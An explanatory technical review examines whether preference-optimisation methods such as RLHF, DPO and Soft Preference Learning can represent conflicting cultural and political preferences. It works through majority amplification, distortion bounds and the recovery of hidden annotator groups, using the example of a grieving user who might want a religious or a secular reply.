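# Can preference optimisation learn conflicting human preferences across cultural and political divides?

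## How models learn from comparisons, and what learning conflicting preferences could mean

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model to fit people's choices between possible responses. A language model learns from a very large body of writing which continuations of a text are probable, but a probable continuation is often a poor answer to a user's question. Developers therefore show people two or more responses to the same prompt, record which one each person picks, and make responses of that kind more probable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this approach to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3,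 which had 175 billion.

The people who compare responses do not all want the same thing. The InstructGPT labellers were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to align one system to everyone's preferences at once. Some disagreement comes from carelessness or different tastes in length and layout, but some follows cultural, religious and political lines. Researchers call preferences heterogeneous when they differ in direction between people, so that no single ranking of responses suits everyone. Whether the standard methods can learn such preferences, including those of minorities, depends on how they turn choices into changes in the model.

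### From a prompt to a preference dataset

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One group of users would like a reply that affirms their faith ("May the love and support of your faith bring you strength"), while another would like a secular one ("Remember that healing takes time").

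The developers first generate a candidate set, the responses an annotator will choose among. They usually do this by temperature sampling, which draws each response independently and at random from the model's output probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. Two to four candidates is common, though the InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine at a time, which gives 6 to 36 pairs.

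Drawing candidate replies independently can leave annotators unable to express a preference for replies the model rarely gives. If a model gives a religious reply to this prompt 2% of the time (an invented figure), the chance that four independent draws include at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%. In the other 92% of candidate sets, a devout annotator sees four secular replies, so her choice may reveal a preference about warmth or length but not about religion. Zhang, Milli and colleagues make this their central point and propose generating the candidates together so that they differ (negatively-correlated sampling).

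Annotators then choose the response they prefer, and each choice goes into the preference dataset as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers commonly combine many people's choices into pooled data without recording who made each one.

### Fitting a reward to the choices

To learn from the dataset one needs an assumption about how choices come about. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

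$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for how good y is as a response to x. The logistic function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for y₁ gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

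The formula has no term for the person choosing. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that the standard formulation assumes each prompt-response pair has one underlying reward, which is fixed but unknown. Under this assumption, the religious and secular replies to the grieving user each have one true value, whoever is asking.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proceeds in two stages from here. Developers first train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a number, by adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under Bradley-Terry. They then train the language model to score well on that reward without moving too far from where it started:

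$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the language model being trained (the "policy"), which assigns a probability to each possible response, and π_ref is the model it started from. The first term is the average reward of the responses that π generates. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities differ more, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalised. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the language model tends to produce only a few high-reward answers. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum,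 Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 in practice.

The best possible solution to this objective has a simple form, and it repays a little arithmetic:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, and Z(x) only makes the resulting probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the earlier model, which gives a religious reply 2% of the time, is trained on labels that all come from devout users, and the reward model gives religious replies a lead of 1. With β at 1, the religious share rises to about 5%. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, roughly 22,000, and the share rises to 99.8%. So within the usual range of β, a modest lead is enough to make a rare kind of reply the dominant one. But if hardly any candidate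 set contained both kinds of reply, the reward model may have learned no lead at all, in which case the share stays at 2% whatever the value of β.

### DPO and the other methods

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to the same solution without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the last equation round, so that it expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus β log Z(x). The Z term is the same for both responses to a prompt and cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leaves a quantity to minimise that contains only the two language models and the data:

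$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The chosen response is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and θ is the parameters of the model being trained. Each ratio compares a response's current probability with its starting probability. A training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the steps are largest for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. DPO is derived using the Bradley-Terry model, so it also assumes one reward for everybody.

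Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a simpler method, in which developers train the model to imitate given responses by making them more probable word by word. In the InstructGPT pipeline, SFT came first and used answers that labellers had written. When developers use SFT to learn preferences, they train the model on the chosen responses and ignore the rejected ones.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. The model generates a group of responses to one prompt (64 in that paper), and a reward model scores them. Training then makes each response more or less probable depending on how many standard deviations its score is above or below the group's average. If every response in the group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

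Steering by examples does not change the model's parameters. The developer places a few prompts, each with its chosen response, at the start of the model's input, and the model continues in the same manner. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used ten such examples in their experiments.

### Direction, noise and strength of feeling

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators pick the secular reply to the grieving user and 20 pick the religious one. The annotators may be divided, each firmly wanting the reply they picked. Or all 100 may lean mildly towards the secular reply, each picking it four times out of five. Bradley-Terry gives the secular reply the same lead in score in both cases, ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Following the majority is sensible if the annotators are wavering, because it averages out their slips, but if they are divided, it gives 20 people a reply they do not want.

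*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls both cases "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is hidden context in pooled data, and so is a momentary lapse of judgement.

Most of the disagreement in two preference datasets did not involve annotator error, according to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). In both datasets, several people had judged each pair of responses. Leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences, the researchers found that annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples they read, over 75% of disagreements involved factors such as the length or complexity of the response or an ambiguous prompt, while outright errors played a part in 14% for MultiPref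 and 24% for HelpSteer2. Reward models trained in the standard way nonetheless favoured one response on divisive pairs about as decisively as on pairs where people agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label.

This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as error. It is much weaker evidence about culture or politics, because the most common cause of disagreement was verbosity, and the authors sorted the disagreements by their own reading and agreed with each other only moderately. Other datasets may be noisier. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset of judgements on helpfulness and harmlessness, and that researchers attribute much of this to chance.

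People can also differ in how strongly they hold a preference, not just in which response they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps school students apply to college, whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families, so training on their choices makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gain a little convenience, while the poorer students lose information that may determine whether they can go to college. To use invented numbers, if 80% of users each gain 1 unit and 20% each lose 10, the change does net harm even though users favour it four to one. A choice between two responses doesn't show how much either outcome matters to the person choosing. Someone who feels strongly might choose more consistently, but someone with a mild, settled taste is just as consistent.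 Some datasets do record strength of preference. In MultiPref, annotators marked each preference as slight or significant, and 11% of all pairs had significant preferences on both sides. The usual Bradley-Terry loss doesn't use these marks.

### Three questions

"Can preference optimisation learn conflicting preferences?" can mean at least three things:

1. When all the labels come from one group, can a method learn what that group prefers?
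2. When the labels of several groups go into one pool, does a single model trained on the pool keep the minority's preferences?
3. When nobody has recorded who chose what, can one recover the groups from the choices?

Controlled training experiments are a natural way to test whether a model can learn one group's preferences. The experimenter fixes whose preferences the labels express, varies the candidate responses or the algorithm, and measures whether the tuned model's responses have changed. Zhang, Milli and colleagues did this for four values, the opposite ends of two dimensions along which surveys find that people across the world differ, using a language model in place of human annotators. Annotators in such data all agree about the value in question, so a failure to learn it cannot come from pooling conflicting preferences. Surveys of what people choose and observations of what models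 produce provide indirect evidence, because together they show whether the preferred responses appear among the candidates.

If the share of each group in a population is known, one can work out mathematically which reward or model a pooled objective favours, and so what happens to the 20%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, describes every objective of this type as implicitly a collective decision rule, a voting system that nobody deliberately chose. Proofs about pooling assume that training reaches the optimum and that the comparisons cover the relevant responses. Testing whether the same happens in practice requires training runs on data from real annotators who disagree.

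Recovering the groups depends on identifiability, which means that different populations would produce different data. With a single pair of responses and one choice per person, annotators who all waver can produce the same data as annotators who are firmly divided. Several choices by the same unnamed person might separate the two cases, for instance if people who pick the religious reply here also pick the traditional reply to a question about marriage. Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a more limited tool, a reward model that estimates a spread of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. They trained it on pooled labels from HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and used it to flag responses on which the two standards conflict. This detects disagreement without identifying who belongs to which side. The two sides also came from different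 instructions to raters, which is an easier case than a difference in culture.

Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A developer might train one good model on devout users' labels and another on secular users' labels, yet find that a model trained on both sets gives almost only secular replies. Careful records of who chose which reply don't help either if none of the replies offered were religious.

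### What a model should do with the disagreement

Even if a developer knows both groups' preferences, it is not obvious what the model should reply. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three possible aims, and researchers still use its names for them in 2026.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so the grieving user would get a reply that offers both religious and secular comfort. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public finds acceptable.) Someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice gives false balance. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a perspective that the user or developer specifies, so the devout user gets a religious reply and the secular user a secular one. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*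 (2026) counts personalisation, which steers a model to a single user's values, as a form of steerable pluralism. A perspective as coarse as "a religious person" risks stereotyping. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 20% of that population favours a religious reply, 20% of the model's replies are religious. This suits a model that simulates survey respondents better than one that talks to the bereaved, since any one user would often get the wrong kind of reply.

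Sorensen and colleagues also gave some early evidence that tuning works against the distributional aim. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice opinion questions, before and after tuning, with the answers of people in several countries. After tuning, the answers of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were further from the Japanese distribution (0.55, up from 0.40) and the American one (0.53, up from 0.37), on a scale where 0 means identical. Nearly every other model moved the same way. Because the comparison used finished models, it can't show which part of the tuning was responsible. They expected RLHF to help with the Overton aim only to the extent that annotators reward balanced replies, and people tend to prefer assertive ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model with the range of views as an explicit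 target.

The aims can also conflict. A model that puts both kinds of comfort into every reply meets the Overton aim but not the distributional one, because few people asked to console a friend would offer both.

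## Theory: what one model learns from pooled, conflicting comparisons

A training method learns only how often each response beats the others from pooled data. If it had unlimited comparisons and training reached the optimum, the objective would determine what happened to a minority's preference, and more data of the same kind wouldn't change the result.

### Two replies and a divided population

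Let a share p of annotators prefer reply A and the rest reply B, and write g for the reward gap r(A) − r(B). The average Bradley-Terry loss over the pool is

$$-\,p\,\log \sigma(g)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big)$$

This loss has slope σ(g) − p, so it is smallest where σ(g) = p, which means g = log(p/(1−p)). For a 60–40 split, the gap g is about 0.41. At this stage the minority is not disadvantaged, because the reward model predicts the population's split exactly.

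The distortion enters when developers train the language model on that reward. The optimal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(r/β), so the odds of A against B become

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The odds in the population are raised to the power 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. If the model starts out giving both replies equally often, it ends up giving the majority's reply this often:

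| Share preferring A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

DPO has the same optimum, so the table applies to it too. Slocum and colleagues prove the result in the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. They extend it to more than two responses if a single set of rewards can reproduce the population's choices.

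The trained model's replies depend on its starting odds as well as the annotators' votes. The model in the example of the grieving user starts out giving a religious reply 2% of the time. If 40% of annotators prefer that reply, training at β = 0.1 reduces its share to about 0.035%, or one reply in 2,800. If 60% prefer it, its share rises to 54% at β = 0.1, but only to 3% at β = 1. So β = 1 reproduces the population's split only when the model starts out equally likely to give either reply.

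### Rewarding variety separately

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, even though without any penalty the optimal model would give the majority's reply every time. They split the penalty into a cross-entropy term, which discourages responses that were improbable under the original model, and an entropy term, which rewards spreading probability over many responses. The same coefficient, β, weights both terms, so developers who choose a small β to let the model move away from its starting point also remove most of the reward for variety.

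Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives each term its own weight:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] + \alpha\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) the cross-entropy. Setting α equal to β recovers ordinary RLHF. The optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α), so only α controls how far training exaggerates the majority's lead. With α = 1 and equal starting odds, a population split 60–40 produces a model that gives the two replies in the same proportions. With α still at 1 and β = 0.1, the religious reply's 2% starting share matters much less than before, and the reply ends up with about 31% if 40% of annotators prefer it.

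To test the method, the researchers trained versions of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, they compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at various sampling temperatures, pairing three measures of quality with three of diversity. Soft Preference Learning had the better trade-off in all nine pairings, and in six of the nine when they added common filters that stop a model from sampling very improbable words. On hard school-mathematics problems, models trained with Soft Preference Learning solved 58% at least once in 128 attempts, against 49% for DPO and 54% for DPO at a slightly raised temperature. DPO was better on nearly all easy and medium problems. Higher values of α also made the models less overconfident on multiple-choice questions.

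The experiment closest to politics used the 60 statements of the Political Compass, an online test of economic and social views. Each model wrote 32 answers to each statement, and a judge model placed each answer on a four-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Answers varied more under Soft Preference Learning than under DPO. Answers from DPO at a temperature of 1.4 varied about as much, but they often broke down into strings of unrelated words.

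More varied answers don't necessarily represent people's views. The researchers didn't compare the spread of political answers with any population's views, and they trained on a general dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, not on the preferences of known groups. In the political test, they also set α at only twice β, with β at 0.1. At that setting, the formula above would still give a 60% majority about 88% of the replies. Exact proportionality would need α at ten times β, but the researchers report that quality drops when α is large and that the method worked best at intermediate values.

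### Strength of preference

Proportional output would still ignore how much each reply matters to people. Let 60% of people favour A by 5 units of utility and 40% favour B by 10. Choosing A over B gains the first group 0.6 × 5 = 3 units per head of the population and costs the second group 0.4 × 10 = 4, so B is better on average. If each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry with their own utilities, A's share of the choices is

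$$0.6\,\sigma(5) + 0.4\,\sigma(-10) \approx 0.596$$

A fitted reward model therefore prefers A, and at β = 0.1 with equal starting odds, the tuned model gives A about 98% of the time. A person who favours a reply by 5 units picks it 99.3% of the time. Doubling the strength of that preference adds less than one percentage point, because the logistic function is nearly flat at both 5 and 10 units.

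Comparisons do reveal the strength of preferences when people choose inconsistently. If we divide every utility in the example by ten, the first group favours A by 0.5 and the second favours B by 1. A then wins only 48% of comparisons, and the fitted reward correctly ranks B above A. Such inconsistency is less likely on cultural and political questions, where people's preferences are often settled.

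Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators compare pairs drawn uniformly at random from any number of responses, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by its average probability of beating another. Averaging percentiles gives the same ranking, where a response's percentile for each person is its position among that person's utilities for all the responses. If utilities follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, percentiles compress the extremes, so someone who finds a response intolerable lowers its score little more than someone who finds it poor.

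The ranking agrees with average utility if, for example, people's deviations from the average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each. Random lapses of judgement may well meet this condition, but a division over religion doesn't, because a person who likes the religious reply more than average will tend to like the secular one less. The researchers also prove that no algorithm that fits one utility function to pooled, noiseless comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited data. Changing the loss function can't remove this limit, because populations with different average utilities can produce identical data.

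A model should not necessarily give more weight to people with stronger preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and giving stronger preferences more weight would give everyone a reason to exaggerate.

### More than two replies

With two replies, Borda count and majority rule pick the same winner. With three they can differ. Let the grieving user's possible replies be secular, religious and mixed, and let the population divide as follows (the shares are invented):

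- 60% prefer secular to mixed, and mixed to religious.
- 40% prefer mixed to religious, and religious to secular.

The secular reply beats each of the others by 60 to 40. The mixed reply loses to the secular one but beats the religious one unanimously, so it wins 70% of its comparisons on average, against 60% for the secular reply. Fitting Bradley-Terry to equal numbers of each pair gives the mixed reply a reward about 0.3 higher than the secular reply's. At β = 0.1, if all three replies start out equally likely, the tuned model gives the mixed reply more than 95% of the time. Pooling has produced a compromise that suits the minority, even though a majority prefers the secular reply.

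This outcome also gives people a reason to lie. If the secular majority claimed to like the mixed reply least, that reply would win only 40% of its comparisons and the secular reply would rank first. Voting theorists have long known that Borda count encourages this kind of misreporting, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that RLHF does too.

The same population can yield a different winner if annotators compare some pairs more often than others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, explain why by showing when a set of rewards could reproduce the preferences in a dataset. Rewards can do this exactly when each response can be given a positive number such that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. Datasets whose winners and losers come independently from two separate sources meet this condition.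 The three-reply population above doesn't, because odds of 60 to 40 for the secular reply against each of the other two would require those two to be tied, but everyone prefers the mixed reply to the remaining one.

When no rewards fit exactly, Bradley-Terry training minimises the average error. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the loss equals a constant plus the sum of the KL divergences between true and predicted preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So the fit is best for the pairs that annotators see most. Suppose that 80% of the comparisons in the example are between the secular and mixed replies, with 10% for each other pair. Then the secular reply has the highest reward by about 0.29, and at β = 0.1 it makes up about 95% of the model's output. The model has gone from nearly always giving the mixed reply to nearly always giving the secular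 one, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed. If one kind of reply never appears among the candidates, the loss places no constraint on it.

A good statistical fit is not evidence that people agree. The 60–40 split over two replies satisfies the condition perfectly, so a developer who checked only how well the reward model predicted held-out choices would not notice the disagreement. Pukdee and colleagues find that, with finite data, learning is slower when rewards lie close together and when the comparisons link the responses poorly.

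### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantify this loss with a measure called distortion. A method's distortion is the best average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the learned policy always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half.

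Each person in the model has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response, and chooses y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(s · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The number s measures how reliably choices follow utility. The paper writes it as β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty. If someone would choose their worst response over their best only 1% of the time, s is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes a single comparison. No method can then guarantee a distortion below

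$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

once there are many possible responses. At s = 4.6 this is about 2.34. The proof builds a population in which the data reveal nothing. For a concrete version, let one special response be worth 1 to 19% of people, who value all the others at 0. The remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and every other at 0.1. The strong preferences of the few and the weak preferences of the many then cancel, and each response wins half of its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.19, more than twice the 0.08 of any other, but the records look like coin tosses. It happens to be the minority's response that gets lost.

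Methods differ in how close they come to this limit. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use rewards. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the limit, for any population and any way of choosing annotators' pairs. RLHF and DPO do worse. Without a constraint on how far the model may move, their distortion is at most the square of the limit (5.5 at s = 4.6), and for large s it is at least about s, twice the limit. With such a constraint, it can grow exponentially in s.

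The exponential case shows that the error doesn't always favour the majority. In the construction, nearly everyone loves response c, slightly likes response a and gets no value from response b, while a tiny minority wants only b. The original model almost never produces c, and training isn't allowed to change it enough to start, so the choice is between a and b. But most comparisons set a or b against c. Both usually lose, and b loses slightly less often because the minority prefers it. It therefore earns a higher reward than a, and the trained model produces b even though it is useless to nearly everyone.

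How far these results apply to real training is uncertain. The exponential case requires that the responses annotators compare appear at very different frequencies than in the original model's output. Developers often draw candidates from that model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform in that case. They also show that RLHF's distortion can be unlimited when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently. Negatively correlated sampling deliberately makes the two draws dependent, so the more favourable bounds do not cover it. This does not prove that it does harm, since the theorem shows only that some correlated ways of pairing are bad.

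Low distortion also doesn't guarantee that a minority's preference is kept. With the original 60–40 split over two replies, unconstrained NLHF always gives the majority's reply, because that is the only policy that no other policy beats. Gölz and colleagues regard high average utility as necessary but not sufficient, and leave fairness to future work.

### When the model cannot represent every preference

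So far the policy could give any probability to any response. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompt and response, so raising one response's probability changes others too. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limit also makes DPO's result depend on which pairs annotators compare. In effect, DPO fits the true rewards as closely as the model's parameters allow, again weighting each pair by its frequency in the data.

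Their example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, on which everyone agrees. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses in the proportions e^θ : e^(−θ) : 1. θ starts at zero, so each response initially has a one-third chance. Increasing the first response's probability relative to the third requires raising θ, which lowers the probability of the second response, the best one.

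If nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third, DPO raises θ, because people rightly prefer the first. At β = 1, training settles near θ = 1. The best response drops from 33% of the output to 9%, and the average reward falls from the untrained model's 1 to about 0.85. If annotators had mostly compared the best response with either of the others, DPO would have lowered θ. Two-stage RLHF with the true rewards could not end up with a lower average reward than it started with, so RLHF and DPO are no longer equivalent.

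This failure can occur even when everyone agrees, so it is separate from majority amplification. It could still affect minorities more if the responses they prefer rarely appear in comparisons, because errors on rare pairs add little to DPO's loss. Gopalan and colleagues don't test that. Their example is also extreme because its model has only one parameter, and their general analysis applies to large β, where the model stays close to its starting point, while practitioners use small values. Their proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds extra variables to the loss so that the fit depends less on what the model can express. In their experiments with language models, it matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

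### Is following the majority a fault?

Amplification can be defended as a form of majority rule, which people accept in elections. If 60% of people prefer A, strict majority rule would choose A every time, so a model that chooses A 98% of the time gives the minority slightly more than majority rule would. Slocum and colleagues concede that amplification also helps to filter out labelling errors where disagreement is mostly noise.

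Amplification also gives more users the reply they prefer than matching the population does, an advantage that gets less attention. Suppose the model knows nothing about the user, who is drawn from the same 60–40 population. A model that always gives A provides the preferred reply in 60% of conversations, while a model that gives A 60% of the time provides it in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. Matching the population does spare the minority from nearly always getting the wrong reply, so anyone who objects to the jump from 60% to 98% has to care about how the failures are distributed, and not just how many there are.

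Even so, this defence is limited, because whether the majority gets its way depends on β, which developers choose for technical reasons. The reply preferred by a 51% majority gets 60% of the output at one common setting and 98% at another. If a 60% majority prefers a reply that starts with a 2% probability, that reply gets barely more than half of the output at β = 0.1. With three replies, the majority's favourite can lose to a compromise, and the winner can change with the mix of pairs compared. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes this kind of implicit voting rule, but the rule has a weak claim to the legitimacy of a vote when its result depends on an engineering parameter. The labellers may also not be the people affected. InstructGPT had about 40 labellers, who could hardly represent all its users.

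Majority rule is most compelling where a group needs one decision for everybody, such as a single tax rate, but a model can give different replies to different people. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give an example with two equally large groups, each of which values its own preferred reply at 1 and the other group's at 0. A policy that treats all users alike achieves an average utility of 1/2, whatever mix of the two replies it gives. Choosing the reply according to the user's group raises the average to 1.

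Their algorithm trains one policy that takes into account the user's groups, which can overlap. With enough data it meets the limit of Gölz and colleagues for every group at once, and it does better for groups whose members largely agree. The amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups but depends heavily on the size of the smallest. For the same guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of users needs about twenty times as large a pool as one that makes up 20%. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, against 1.28 for NLHF. Rating coffees is very different from open-ended conversation about religion or politics. The algorithm also needs to know each user's groups during training and afterwards, and pooled data leave that information out.

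## Theory: when comparison data can reveal hidden groups

A developer who wants to give different groups different replies needs to know what each group prefers. If nobody recorded who made which comparison, the developer has to infer this from the choices alone, which is sometimes impossible no matter how many choices there are.

Take the grieving user again, and call the secular reply A, a mixed reply B and the religious reply C. Imagine two populations in which everyone always chooses according to their own ranking:

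- In the divided population, half the people rank A over B over C, and the other half rank C over B over A.
- In the scattered population, all six possible rankings are equally common.

If each person compares just one pair, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. The two datasets are statistically identical, so no algorithm can tell which population produced them. Bradley-Terry training gives all three replies the same reward in either case and leaves the language model unchanged. Yet the populations need different treatment, because two models, one secular and one religious, would give everyone in the divided population their favourite reply but would fail the third of the scattered population who like the mixed reply best.

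Asking people to pick the best of all three replies distinguishes the populations, because nobody in the divided population picks B, while a third of people in the scattered one do. Together with the 50–50 splits, B's lack of votes also determines the divided population's rankings. Half the people prefer B to A, but B is nobody's favourite, so that half must rank C over B over A. By the same reasoning, the half who prefer B to C must rank A over B over C.

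Another remedy is to keep the pairs but ask each person about two of them, A against B and B against C. In the divided population, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. In the scattered population, only one in three people who prefer A to B also prefers B to C. The developer needs a record that the same person gave both answers, but doesn't need anyone's name.

### Three options instead of two

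Real annotators are less consistent than these. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that the problem with pairs remains when people choose noisily. In their analysis, a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and the weights differ between people. For a simple case, take a single feature, religiousness, which is +1 for the religious reply, 0 for the mixed reply and −1 for the secular one. Half the population gives this feature a weight of w and the other half −w. The share of people who choose the religious reply over the mixed one is then

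$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-w) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever the value of w. A bitterly divided population produces the same data as one in which nobody cares about religion.

In the standard extension of Bradley-Terry to three options, the probability of choosing a reply is proportional to e raised to its reward. People in both halves therefore pick the mixed reply with probability 1/(eʷ + 1 + e⁻ʷ). This is 33% when w is 0, 24% when it is 1 and less than 5% when it is 3, so researchers can infer how divided the population is from the mixed reply's share of the votes.

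The general theorem comes from econometrics, where Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012 for models of consumer choice. One choice per person from three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights, given unlimited people and some conditions:

- Rewards are a weighted sum of features that the developer knows.
- Those features vary freely across the candidate sets.
- The candidates a person sees don't depend on that person's weights.
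- Extreme weights are sufficiently rare (normal and uniform distributions qualify).

A developer could easily violate the second and third conditions. If hardly any candidate set contains a religious reply, a third option won't reveal how much people care about religion. If users compare answers to their own questions, devout users will see different candidates because they ask different things. Even where the theorem holds, the comparisons reveal the kinds of people in the population and the share of each, but not which kind each annotator is.

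Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each annotator made one choice between short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy". For the two opposed personalities, models trained on two-way choices predicted 52% and 55% of preferences, hardly better than guessing. Three-way choices helped here, as the theory predicted, but raised both figures only to 58%, far below the 76% and 77% reached by models trained with the true personality labels and plenty of data. Three-way choices did not help with the third personality, for which ordinary DPO on the pooled data did best among the methods without labels.

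### Two answers from the same person

An even split can mean that individuals waver, that people are lastingly divided, or that they have no preference and choose only because the interface requires an answer. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous choices between two options are compatible with all three explanations and with any mixture of them.

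Asking people the same question twice distinguishes lasting division between them from individual wavering. If a population is evenly split between two firm views, two strangers disagree half the time but nobody contradicts herself. If everyone wavers equally, people contradict themselves as often as strangers disagree. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates is half the variance in people's average answers, with answers coded as +1 and −1. Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. The researchers tested this approach only on data simulated from their own model, which assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on her first. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make wavering look like conviction.

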